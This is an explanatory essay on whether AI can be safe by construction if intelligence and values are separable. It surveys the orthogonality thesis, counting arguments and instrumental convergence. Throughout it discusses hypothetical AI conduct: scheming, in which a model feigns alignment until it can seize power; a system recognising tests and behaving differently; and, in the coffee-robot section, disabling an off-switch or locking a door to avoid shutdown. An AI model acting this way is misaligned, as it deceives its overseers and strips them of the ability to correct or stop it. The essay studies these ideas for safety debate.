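# Whether AI can be made safe by construction if intelligence and values are separable

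## What separability means and what each side concludes from it

Separability, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is true, a machine could be more intelligent than any human and have no goal except calculating the digits of pi. The claim comes early in most arguments over AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by an AI pursuing goals people did not intend.

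Many people on both sides accept that intelligence and values are separable. The cautious side thinks catastrophe is likely, or at least too likely to accept until someone has shown that AI is safe. They reason that intelligence doesn't bring good values with it, so a capable machine is dangerous unless someone first solves the hard problem of giving it good ones. The confident side thinks ordinary design, training and correction will very probably prevent catastrophe. They reason that because intelligence brings no values at all, it brings no bad ones, and designers are free to choose safe goals or leave goals out. Neither conclusion follows from separability alone, and most of the dispute is over the premises each side adds.

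### Bostrom's thesis and the paperclip maker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He described a graph with intelligence and final goals as its axes, where each point is a possible agent, meaning a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects. He argued that an agent at almost any point on the intelligence axis could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so a machine can be very intelligent without having what people would call wisdom. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think anyone who fully understands morality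 must be motivated by it.

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps with something else. Bostrom's earlier *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives the standard illustration, a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field) whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Paperclips are its final goal. Steel, electricity, faster computers and staying switched on are instrumental goals. For the owner of an ordinary paperclip company, paperclips are themselves an instrumental goal, because they are only a way to make money.

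Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, uses a thought experiment in *Orthogonality Thesis* to argue that such a machine could exist. If rich aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would find no special intellectual difficulty in the job. They would do the research, plan ahead and remember to eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do all the same reasoning just as well. The weak form of the thesis is that an agent of this kind exists somewhere among all possible designs. The strong form adds that it need not be more complicated, or worse at thinking, than an agent with nobler aims.

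Both forms of the thesis are claims about what could exist, as their defenders acknowledge. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, including one that respects humans. Yudkowsky concludes from the thesis that building a nice AI is possible, but so is trying and failing, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice anyway.

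### The same premise as a comfort

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and well-known sceptic about AI catastrophe, starts from nearly the same premise as Bostrom. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he wrote that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is different from wanting something. Pinker uses this premise to argue against the fear of AI catastrophe. Humans are both clever and inclined to dominate, he argues, because their reasoning evolved through natural selection, a competitive process, alongside goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. An engineered machine has no such history. It could just as easily resemble the shmoos, he suggested in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for hungry humans.

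In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argued that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but not the goal itself. They wrote that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador argued that because AI never had to evolve a survival instinct, its intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

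If intelligence and values are separable, a superintelligence need not want power any more than it need be benevolent. The cautious side accepts this limited point. Bostrom wrote, on the same page as the paperclip example, that a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its top goal and no desire to revolt. Caplan (2016), a sceptical economist who answered Yudkowsky's premises point by point, agreed in turn that AIs are not "automatically nice".

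One weakness in this reassurance is that a machine can lack an instinct and still show the behaviour. A paperclip maker with no fear of death will make more paperclips if it keeps running, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent its own shutdown. Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence: some intermediate aims, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the point about survival explicitly in *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The biology in Pinker's and LeCun's articles explains where human ambition came from, but not whether careful planning toward an unrelated goal would lead to similar conduct. Whether real machines would plan that way is also disputed.

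The other weakness is in the word "set". LeCun and Zador assume that a machine will have whatever goal people put into it. That is a fair description of a program whose goals engineers write out line by line, but it fits current language models much less well.

Pinker also argues that the paperclip story refutes itself. He says it requires engineers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe untested, and a machine that can transmute elements but cannot work out what people meant by a simple request. He considers weighing conflicting goals and understanding a speaker's intentions part of intelligence. His point about the engineers is serious, though its strength depends on how much testing can reveal. His point about the machine is hard to reconcile with his own premise that goals are extraneous to intelligence, because on that premise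 a machine may understand exactly what people meant and have no motive to do it. In *Orthogonality*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a machine that "could ace a written exam on ethics" while acting on some other basis. Pinker's argument regains its force if training reliably makes "do what people mean" the machine's own goal, but a definition of intelligence cannot settle whether training does that.

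### How goals get into a machine

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and his team describe agency as a matter of degree that depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly it aims at goals, and what it can do in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but unable to act. A designer who wants a safer machine can therefore try to reduce any of the three and keep the others.

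An objective is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to maximize or minimize. For a chess program, it might be the chance of winning. A world model is the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including the effects of the system's own actions. The rules of chess provide nearly all of the world model a chess program needs, but a machine that gives medical advice would need a much larger one to predict what patients do with the advice and what happens to them afterwards.

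Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are trained in two stages. In the first, the model predicts how a piece of text continues, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a model that contains a great deal of information about the world and can imitate many kinds of writer. In the second stage, people judge the model's answers, and the algorithm strengthens whatever inside the model produced the answers they liked.

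Engineers choose the objective in both stages, but they never write down the goal that the finished model will pursue, if it pursues one. They get a model that behaved well on the training examples, and more than one goal can fit the same examples. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful", which match the same feedback. Misalignment is a gap between the goals a system acts on and the goals its designers intended. The confident side is therefore right that designers choose the objective, but how closely a model's goals follow that objective is still an open question.

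### What "safe by construction" can mean

A system is safe by construction when its design rules out a class of harmful behaviour, or makes it very unlikely, before any testing. People use this phrase and the similar "safe by design" for claims of quite different strength.

On the most demanding reading of "safe by construction", the system cannot produce harmful output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says this would require a formal proof that the system obeys a specification for every input it could receive. A specification is a precise written statement of what counts as safe behaviour. The proof holds relative to a world model, so people may still get hurt if the model omits something, even though the proof is valid.

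A weaker guarantee is a proof that harmful output is improbable. The proof sets an upper limit on the probability that the system violates its specification, and a regulator could require a particular limit, much as regulators do for aircraft and nuclear plants. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of this limit, as long as the estimate converges on the true value as the system gets more computing power.

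The weakest claim of safety by construction is that the design removes a known cause of harm. A machine with no goals of its own has no reason to resist shutdown, which is the core of Bengio and colleagues' case for a non-agentic AI that they call safe by design. They also hope for more, including guarantees that tighten with computing power. But removing one cause of harm leaves others in place, and they warn that a user could turn the system back into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, acting on the answer, and feeding the results back in.

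LeCun's version is harder to classify. He wants systems that are controllable and safe "by design not by fine-tuning", according to a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of another talk, says he proposes AI that pursues an objective within built-in guardrails, which are conditions a plan or output must meet before the system may proceed. The summary calls this safe by construction and compares the risk to that of flying. Aircraft do crash, though rarely, and their safety record owes as much to testing and regulation as to design, so the comparison supports at most the claim that harm is improbable.

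Testing works in the opposite direction, using a finished system's behaviour in a sample of situations to infer how it will behave in the rest. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a driverless car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. However, a car that failed exactly that often would still cover a million miles without failing about 37 percent of the time. The inference also assumes that road conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars. Testing is weaker still when people try to defeat the system's safeguards. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its precautions within a day of release. A capable system might even recognise the test and behave differently during it.

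Pinker's confidence rests far more on testing than on construction. He argues that AI will be like any other technology, which engineers develop in steps, test before use and keep adjusting. He points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent from their twentieth-century peaks. Engineers achieved this by studying accidents that society survived, but they could not learn in the same way from a catastrophe in the sense used here.

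Pinker also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down"; they just call it "building bridges." *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Russell co-authored, reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Safety became part of the ordinary meaning of bridge-building only after engineers had that theory.

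### Where the sides part

Once separability is common ground, five questions divide the two sides:

1. How likely are real methods of building AI to produce harmful goals?
2. Do most goals, innocent-sounding ones included, give a machine reasons to seek power?
3. Is there a design that would be safe by construction?
4. Would it work in practice, with limited computing power and people trying to break it?
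5. Would companies and governments build that design and not a more dangerous one?

People see no need for a special design if they think AI is unlikely to have harmful goals and doesn't generally tend to seek power. Anyone who worries about either possibility needs a safe design to exist, to work and to be adopted over competing designs.

Yudkowsky and Soares are the most pessimistic. Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. Their confidence comes from instrumental convergence and from their view that training produces strange and unintended goals. It does not come from separability, which they say shows nothing about how easy or hard any particular goal is to instil. Yudkowsky thinks a nice AI is possible, but he and Soares think nobody is close to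 knowing how to make one, and they want development to stop.

Bengio and Russell share much of this worry but are more hopeful that AI can be designed to be safe. Both co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI," which argues that no existing approach has convincingly solved the problem and proposes seeking mathematical guarantees of safety. Bengio's team thinks current training methods may well produce agents that try to preserve themselves, and would rather build powerful systems that are not agents.

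Pinker answers no to the questions about harmful goals and power-seeking, but separability is only part of his argument. He also doubts that "artificial general intelligence" is a coherent idea, and he thinks a rebellious machine would be helpless without human cooperation. Some of this is now out of date. He described the AI systems of 2019 as idiot savants, each limited to the task it was built for, but by 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that language models showed some general intelligence and that the leading companies were building agents to do nearly everything people do.

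LeCun cannot rely on that doubt, since he expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence" in every domain where humans are intelligent, according to slides reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. He relies instead on machines having no drive to dominate and on the guardrails he proposes. He also criticizes language models for getting their safety from fine-tuning, which puts him closer to the cautious side than his reputation suggests, at least on today's systems.

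The sharpest contrast over what people will build is between Pinker and Bengio. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer is "Don't build one." Bengio and colleagues list the reasons somebody might build one: profit, military rivalry, wishful thinking about the risks and, in a few cases, a wish to see AI replace humanity.

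## Whether a lack of built-in benevolence makes harmful goals likely

If intelligence and values are separable, a machine's capability is no reason to expect it to be kind. Predicting catastrophe also requires an estimate of how often the machines people build will have harmful goals. The word "orthogonal" makes it easy to confuse separability with such an estimate. Bostrom used it for two axes at right angles on a graph of possible agents. Statisticians often use it for uncorrelated variables, and a reader who takes it that way will mistake Bostrom's claim for one about the machines people will build.

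### Possible minds and likely minds

The weak form of the thesis is that a very intelligent machine with a strange goal could exist. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, this implies nothing about what a human researcher would want to build. One of his arguments for it is that the space of possible designs is very large. If describing a mind takes a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim that *some* mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. He concedes that the argument is very generic. It works about as well for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, though nobody expects many of those to be built.

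The strong form of the orthogonality thesis holds that a machine with a harmful goal need be no more complicated than one with a noble goal. This would help predict which goals AI will have if engineers chose designs for simplicity alone, but they don't. Stuart Armstrong makes a related argument in *General purpose intelligence*, that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with any goal. This is as reassuring as it is worrying, because "any goal" includes good ones.

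The statistical reading is that intelligence and values are unrelated in the minds people will build. Intelligent machines would then have good goals exactly as often as unintelligent ones, but that could be 1 percent of the time or 99 percent, so this reading doesn't forecast whether their goals will be good. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) illustrates the thesis with chess computers, which differ enormously in skill but all have the same goal. Anyone can predict the next chess computer's goal, even though it can't be inferred from the machine's skill.

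A forecast therefore needs a claim about likelihood, which none of these readings contains. The weak form does support a limit on confidence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. If most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, people shouldn't be *extremely* confident before deployment that their agent won't. This is consistent with putting the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent.

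### Critics who think intelligence brings values with it

Some critics attack the premise itself. If intelligence tends to bring good values, harmful goals should become rarer as machines improve.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, objected that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis has to stop believing that education and knowledge make people morally better. He allowed that a machine could master moral philosophy, use it to deceive people and never apply it to its own paperclip goal, and denied only that this was obvious. Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), cites Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg the most striking exception, as evidence.

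Those scientists were all human. They grew up among other people, and most of them cared about some of those people before learning any physics. Someone who cares about others has a reason to act differently on discovering that a regime's racial theories are false, but an agent without that concern could learn the same fact and carry on as before. Aaronson's pattern is therefore weak evidence about machines in general, and somewhat better evidence about machines trained on what those people wrote. Aaronson has since become more cautious. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he admitted that he had not seen as far ahead as they had. He also called the thesis a crucial underpinning of their case, which would indeed fail if intelligence reliably produced benevolence.

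Müller and Cannon object on different grounds. They reconstruct the argument for AI risk from two premises: separability, and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, here meaning an intellect like the human one but far better at nearly everything, while separability concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that somebody else has supplied. A general intelligence could question whether its goal was worth having, as people do. Someone raised to count grains of sand, for example, could realize that there are better ways to spend a life. A purely instrumental intelligence might never question its goal, but Müller and Cannon doubt that it would escape control. Go programs can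 beat every human without any model of the world beyond the board. That example is somewhat less persuasive now that companies have moved from game-playing programs to general agents.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent paperclip maker could reflect on whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but until it changed its mind, it would judge goals by how many paperclips they led to. By that standard, it would nearly always keep its current goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

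Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine switches to preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the machine switches. The machine gives up its goal for the sake of paperclips. Dung makes the same point about a footballer who wants his team to win. He has a reason not to let that wish change, because if it did, he might end up playing for the opposition.

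Müller and Cannon also find it arbitrary that a superintelligent Go player should be able to think "I cannot win if I am turned off" but not "killing all humans has negative utility". Häggström answers that it can consider both thoughts. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought about killing is false, and a good reasoner will reject it. If it means more suffering, the machine can agree that the thought is true and not care.

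Both replies refute the idea that understanding morality would by itself correct a bad goal. They do less to show how a machine would come to have a bad goal, or whether it would have a settled goal at all. Häggström noticed part of this problem. When asked why a paperclip maker couldn't discover a worthier aim, he answered that any machine that did so must have had some other goal all along. He concedes that this is a bit circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible. Dung leaves open how hard it is to design an advanced AI with good or at least harmless goals.

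Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, offers an answer to these replies. A machine clever enough to discover new mathematics might also discover moral truths, and a fully rational machine would act on them. People who find this plausible often cite the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. He has his facts right and plans well for what he wants, yet he still seems irrational, which suggests that goals, as well as plans, can be irrational.

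Häggström points out that this route requires that there be moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent agent be able to learn them, and that learning them compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave each claim even odds, assuming the ones before it, would put the chance of all three at one in eight. Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. If the true morality required agents to maximize pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might convert human brains into some arrangement of matter that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Häggström is sceptical that all three claims are true but gives that some probability, so for him the possibility lowers the risk without removing it.

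A machine that revises its goals follows a path through the space of possible goals. At one extreme, the path could end at almost any goal, and at the other, every path ends at the one true morality. Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea that there are also possibilities between these extremes. If there were a moderate number of endpoints, designers would have to give the machine a starting goal that leads to a good one.

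If intelligence and values are not separable, AI could also be more dangerous. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in his comments on Yudkowsky's page, thought 99 percent confidence in the strong form of the thesis was far too high. He suspected that if the thesis failed, human values were more likely than paperclip-making to be ruled out as an AI's goals. Perhaps only goals tied directly to an AI's own sensory input stay stable in a powerful system, in which case nobody could build one that durably cared about people.

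In the most recent denial of separability, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen argues from biology that values are part of what makes intelligence work in living things. An animal spits out a bitter berry without calculating the odds of poisoning, because natural selection has given it a quick substitute for the calculation. Without such filters, any agent in the real world would face the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and possible actions matter. The combinations multiply too fast for any physical computer, so Heylighen thinks a pure maximizer with a separately added goal could not function. He argues that language models avoid the problem because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text, and so separability does not apply to them.

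An agent needs shortcuts to deal with the frame problem, but those shortcuts need not be humane. A strong chess program ignores most legal moves by using an evaluation aimed only at winning. Heylighen could fairly answer that a chessboard is tiny compared with the world, but people also pursue narrow and even vicious projects in the open world, and their sense of what is relevant serves those projects well. His point about text matters more for judging how likely harmful goals are, because a machine that has learned from billions of human sentences is not a random draw from the space of possible minds. But human writing contains cruelty and fraud as well as kindness, and a model that predicts it well has to learn the patterns of both. Heylighen himself concludes that the real challenge is getting models to apply the ethical values they have learned.

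### The counting argument

The best-known attempt to get from possibility to likelihood works by counting. It has four steps:

1. A capable machine could have any of an enormous number of final goals.
2. Only a tiny fraction of those goals would go well for people if a very powerful machine pursued them.
3. Nothing in the way people build the machine strongly favours that fraction.
4. The machine's goal will therefore probably be a bad one.

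Separability supports only the opening step. The step about the tiny fraction depends on most goals giving a machine reasons to take resources and control away from people. A machine that wanted to arrange one shelf of books neatly and then stop would be useless to humanity, but it is hard to see why it would be a disaster. The step about how people build the machine is a claim about engineering.

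The current form of the argument appears in *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that Yudkowsky and Soares belong to. *The Problem* says that nobody can predict in detail what a superintelligence would do, but that this is no reason for optimism, because "most possible goals" it could have would be very bad for people. It compares treating good and bad outcomes as equally likely to reasoning that a lottery ticket has a 50 percent chance of winning because it either wins or loses, when most of the tickets humanity could draw are losing ones.

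MIRI's researchers support the step about engineering by arguing that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and that current training shapes outward behaviour without reliably instilling goals. These arguments concern what training selects, so they could be right even if counting goals were worthless. The lottery comparison presupposes their conclusion, because a lottery is designed to give every ticket the same chance.

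A goal can differ from what designers intended without leading to catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes two senses of misalignment. In the ordinary sense, an agent's goals are merely unintended or undesirable. In a much more demanding sense, the agent values some goal so highly that achieving it could outweigh, for that agent, the badness of disempowering humanity. Almost every possible goal is misaligned in the ordinary sense, as are the goals of most employees, so counting goals that are misaligned in that sense does not show that catastrophe is likely.

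In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical result rather than a forecast. They imagine researchers who train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, then let it optimize the world with increasing power. In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, and both humans and the agent score each state from 0 to 1. The agent passes if it disagrees with humans on no more than a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if the expected human score falls to the lowest available level as the agent's power grows without limit.

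They prove that when humans consider no state perfect (and don't score every state the same), an agent with catastrophic values can pass whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, the smallest β that permits any disagreement. The agent only has to give the worst state a 1, and it will then steer the world there. Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which has four possible states. Humans give 0.9 to the state where both trains go straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the states where one train turns, and 0 to the state where both turn and crash. The agent agrees about the first three and gives the crash a 1. With twenty switches there would be more than a million states, and a single error among them would be enough.

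The theorem shows that a dangerous agent can pass the test, but not how likely this is. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent at the junction misjudges one randomly chosen state, giving it a random score between 0 and 1. Its values are catastrophic only if that state is the crash (one chance in four) and the score is above 0.9 (one chance in ten), so the probability is 2.5 percent. If there were a million states and only one was the crash, a random error like this would almost never be catastrophic, even though only a perfect test could rule out a catastrophic one. If the process producing the errors tended to overrate crashes, a catastrophic error could be close to certain.

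### Why counting needs a measure

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that counting arguments assume a measure, or a rule for how much weight each possibility gets, without justifying it. They specifically target an argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims until it can escape or gain power. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had considered the argument that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still do well in training, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals. There would then be more possible schemers than non-schemers, so we should expect training to find a schemer.

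Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. A neural network that has learned to add must give the right answer to problems it has never seen, while one that has only memorized its training examples can give any answer to the rest. There are more ways to memorize than to add, so by the same logic training should nearly always produce memorizers. Belrose and Pope do the calculation for a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition. With 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, about 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 examples right. The share of those that also get most of the remaining problems right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to compute, yet the real network learned to add.

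Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on new data. They found many networks that were perfect on the training set but useless outside it, often very close to networks that worked well on new data. Ordinary training did not produce these bad networks. Belrose and Pope conclude that training does not pick at random from all the networks that fit the data, and they estimate the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

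They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because manufacturers make them so that each face is equally likely to come up. Elsewhere the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an essay more sympathetic to the cautious side, uses Bertrand's paradox to show how badly the rule can fail. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line across a circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle with its corners touching the edge.

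| How the random chord is chosen | Chance that it is longer than a side |
|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the edge and join them | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

Two methods of choosing at random can each treat every option equally and still give different results, because "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the choice is made. A person could likewise pick a goal at random from all English sentences, all short computer programs, or all possible settings of a network's internal numbers, and there is no reason to expect the same share of benign goals each time.

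Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right things to count. In a counting argument, an AI is treated as a general planner that could be given any goal. They think a trained network is more likely to be a collection of habits suited to different situations, and that talk of its goal is a convenient summary of its behaviour. If so, nothing in training corresponds to drawing a goal at random from a list. Their objection depends on how capable systems will work inside, which is an open question. MIRI expects such systems to pursue long-term targets stubbornly, because difficult long-term work requires it.

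The replies posted beneath Belrose and Pope's essay accept that a counting argument needs a measure, and they propose counting the settings of a network's internal numbers. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones do. Someone who counts settings rather than functions will correctly predict that networks learn to add, because addition is simpler than a table of arbitrary answers. On this view, the parody fails because it counts functions. But helpfulness to humans is not simple in the same way. One reply compares the single entry "the goal is helpfulness" with an endless list that begins "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus". Another holds that under every reasonable measure anyone has defined, most goals differ from what people want.

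One reader of the essay objected that this argument would also count against image recognition, speech synthesis and chatbots, which work even though they don't follow neatly from any theory of simplicity either. Chatbots even follow instructions in languages that their instruction training left out. The reader also asked what counting possible goals adds once they are weighted by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, infinitely many guesses about its bias are wrong, but a guess near 60 percent is still very likely to be close.

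The strongest reply is that generalizing well to new examples is much weaker evidence about an AI's goal than about its arithmetic. A network that has only memorized its sums will fail on new ones. But an AI that understood its situation and had an entirely different goal from the intended one could still give right answers on new examples, because doing so would help it get deployed. The person who made this reply conceded that if such calculated deception is ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom.

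A similar exchange followed the essay on Bertrand's paradox. A commenter argued that *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* only moves the problem up a level, since almost any measure will give friendly goals a tiny share unless somebody builds human values into it. The essay's author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments. By the same reasoning, the author said, only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution routinely produces legs. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, S. E. Gyges likens these arguments to the creationist claim that proteins are too improbable to have evolved, which counts the possibilities and ignores selection.

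The comparison with legs shows that a process can produce something rare if it selects for it. But legs help an animal survive, and the two sides disagree about whether training selects as dependably for concern about people. The essay's author grants that counting is some evidence and that nobody knows how hard it is to create a process that reliably selects for "don't kill us".

### Starting odds and the selecting factor

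A calculation with invented numbers makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that one possible goal in a million is benign. If the machine's goal were a blind draw, the odds of a benign one would be about 1 to 1,000,000. Now suppose that the design process is 100 million times as likely to land on any given benign goal as on any given harmful one. This number is the selecting factor, and it multiplies the starting odds:

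1/1,000,000 × 100,000,000 = 100

The odds are now 100 to 1 in favour of a benign goal, a probability of about 99 percent. The result is very sensitive to both numbers:

| Selecting factor | One goal in a million is benign | One in a billion | One in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 million | 99% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 10 billion | 99.99% | 91% | 1% |
| 1 trillion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 50% |

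Separability implies that some harmful goals are possible, so a goal picked at random could be harmful. It doesn't determine how rare benign goals are or how strongly real engineering favours them.

The starting odds also matter less than they seem to, because they depend on how the goals are listed. Suppose the million harmful goals are sorted into a thousand families of a thousand each. The starting odds improve to 1 in 1,000. But each family is a thousand times as likely to come up as a single harmful goal was, so the selecting factor drops from 100 million to 100,000, and the final odds are still 100 to 1. As in Bertrand's paradox, different listings can give almost any starting odds. The selecting factor must change to match, because the listing does not affect how often the process produces each kind of machine.

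A commenter on the Bertrand essay reached much the same view, using what the commenter said were the first numbers that came to mind. The commenter wrote that some people start near 50-50 and expect ordinary training to raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent and extra safeguards to raise it to 99. The commenter's own estimate depended almost entirely on beliefs about training. It started at 1 in 10^9999 for a random superintelligent network, then rose to roughly 20 percent once the network had learned from human text and perhaps 50 percent after further training.

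A selecting factor of 100 million is plausible. If each human judgement on an AI's answers ruled out half of the remaining harmful goals and none of the benign ones, it would double the odds of a benign goal, and 27 judgements would multiply them by about 134 million. Companies collect far more than 27. But no number of judgements can change the odds between a harmful goal and a benign one that produce the same answers. MIRI expects a superintelligence with harmful goals to answer as a benign one would, because acting nice until it can seize power is such an obvious strategy. Belrose and Pope think training will almost never produce a machine that follows this strategy.

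## Whether almost any goal gives a machine reasons to seek power

A machine with an unintended goal threatens humanity mainly if pursuing that goal leads it to take control away from people. The cautious side expects this because of instrumental convergence, the idea that some aims help with almost any final goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Bostrom listed five such aims: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources.

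A machine that only wanted to calculate digits of pi could, like the paperclip maker, have these aims without any drive to dominate. Bostrom argued that it might see human beings as both a threat and raw material.

### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it can't do "if it's dead". Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth V to the robot, that somebody will switch it off on the way with probability p, and that disabling the switch costs it c. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected value is (1 − p)V. If it disables the switch, it gets V − c. Disabling the switch is therefore better whenever

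pV > c

The left side is the robot's expected loss from leaving the switch alone. With V = 1 and p = 0.01, that loss is 0.01. If the robot loses nothing by disabling the switch, it disables it, however small the risk of being switched off. If engineers add a penalty of 0.05 for disabling the switch, the robot leaves it alone and accepts a 1 percent chance of failure.

But the penalty covers only what the engineers listed. Suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door behind it so that nobody can reach the switch in time, and the engineers didn't think to penalize that.

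| What the robot does | Chance of delivering the coffee | Penalty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 99% | 0 | 0.99 |
| Disables the switch | 100% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Locks the door | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

The robot locks the door. Engineers could penalize that too, but the robot would then use any other method they had not penalized. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes Russell's general version of the problem: when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extreme values. In this example, the state of the door is one of those other variables.

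The example assumes that the robot maximizes a single quantity, understands what the switch does and can plan around it. A machine that only repeats movements it learned in training would do none of this.

### LeCun, Zador and Russell in 2019

When LeCun shared his and Zador's Scientific American article on Facebook, Russell, Bengio and others argued with them in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a robot with a button that switches off the human who might otherwise switch off the robot. He said that pressing it is part of the best solution, with "no hatred, no desire for power" involved. He called this a simple mathematical observation, which is correct provided that pressing the button carries no penalty for the robot.

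One of LeCun's five replies was that the robot's interest in survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off then. That is true of errands, but the robot still has that interest until the coffee arrives, and some goals have no end. Elliot Olds, another participant, had already given the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market.

LeCun's main reply was that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, which he compared to building cars without brakes. Such a term works like the penalty c in the coffee example and deters the misconduct that engineers foresaw. Richard Mallah objected that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that people have strong incentives to sell AI before they get it right.

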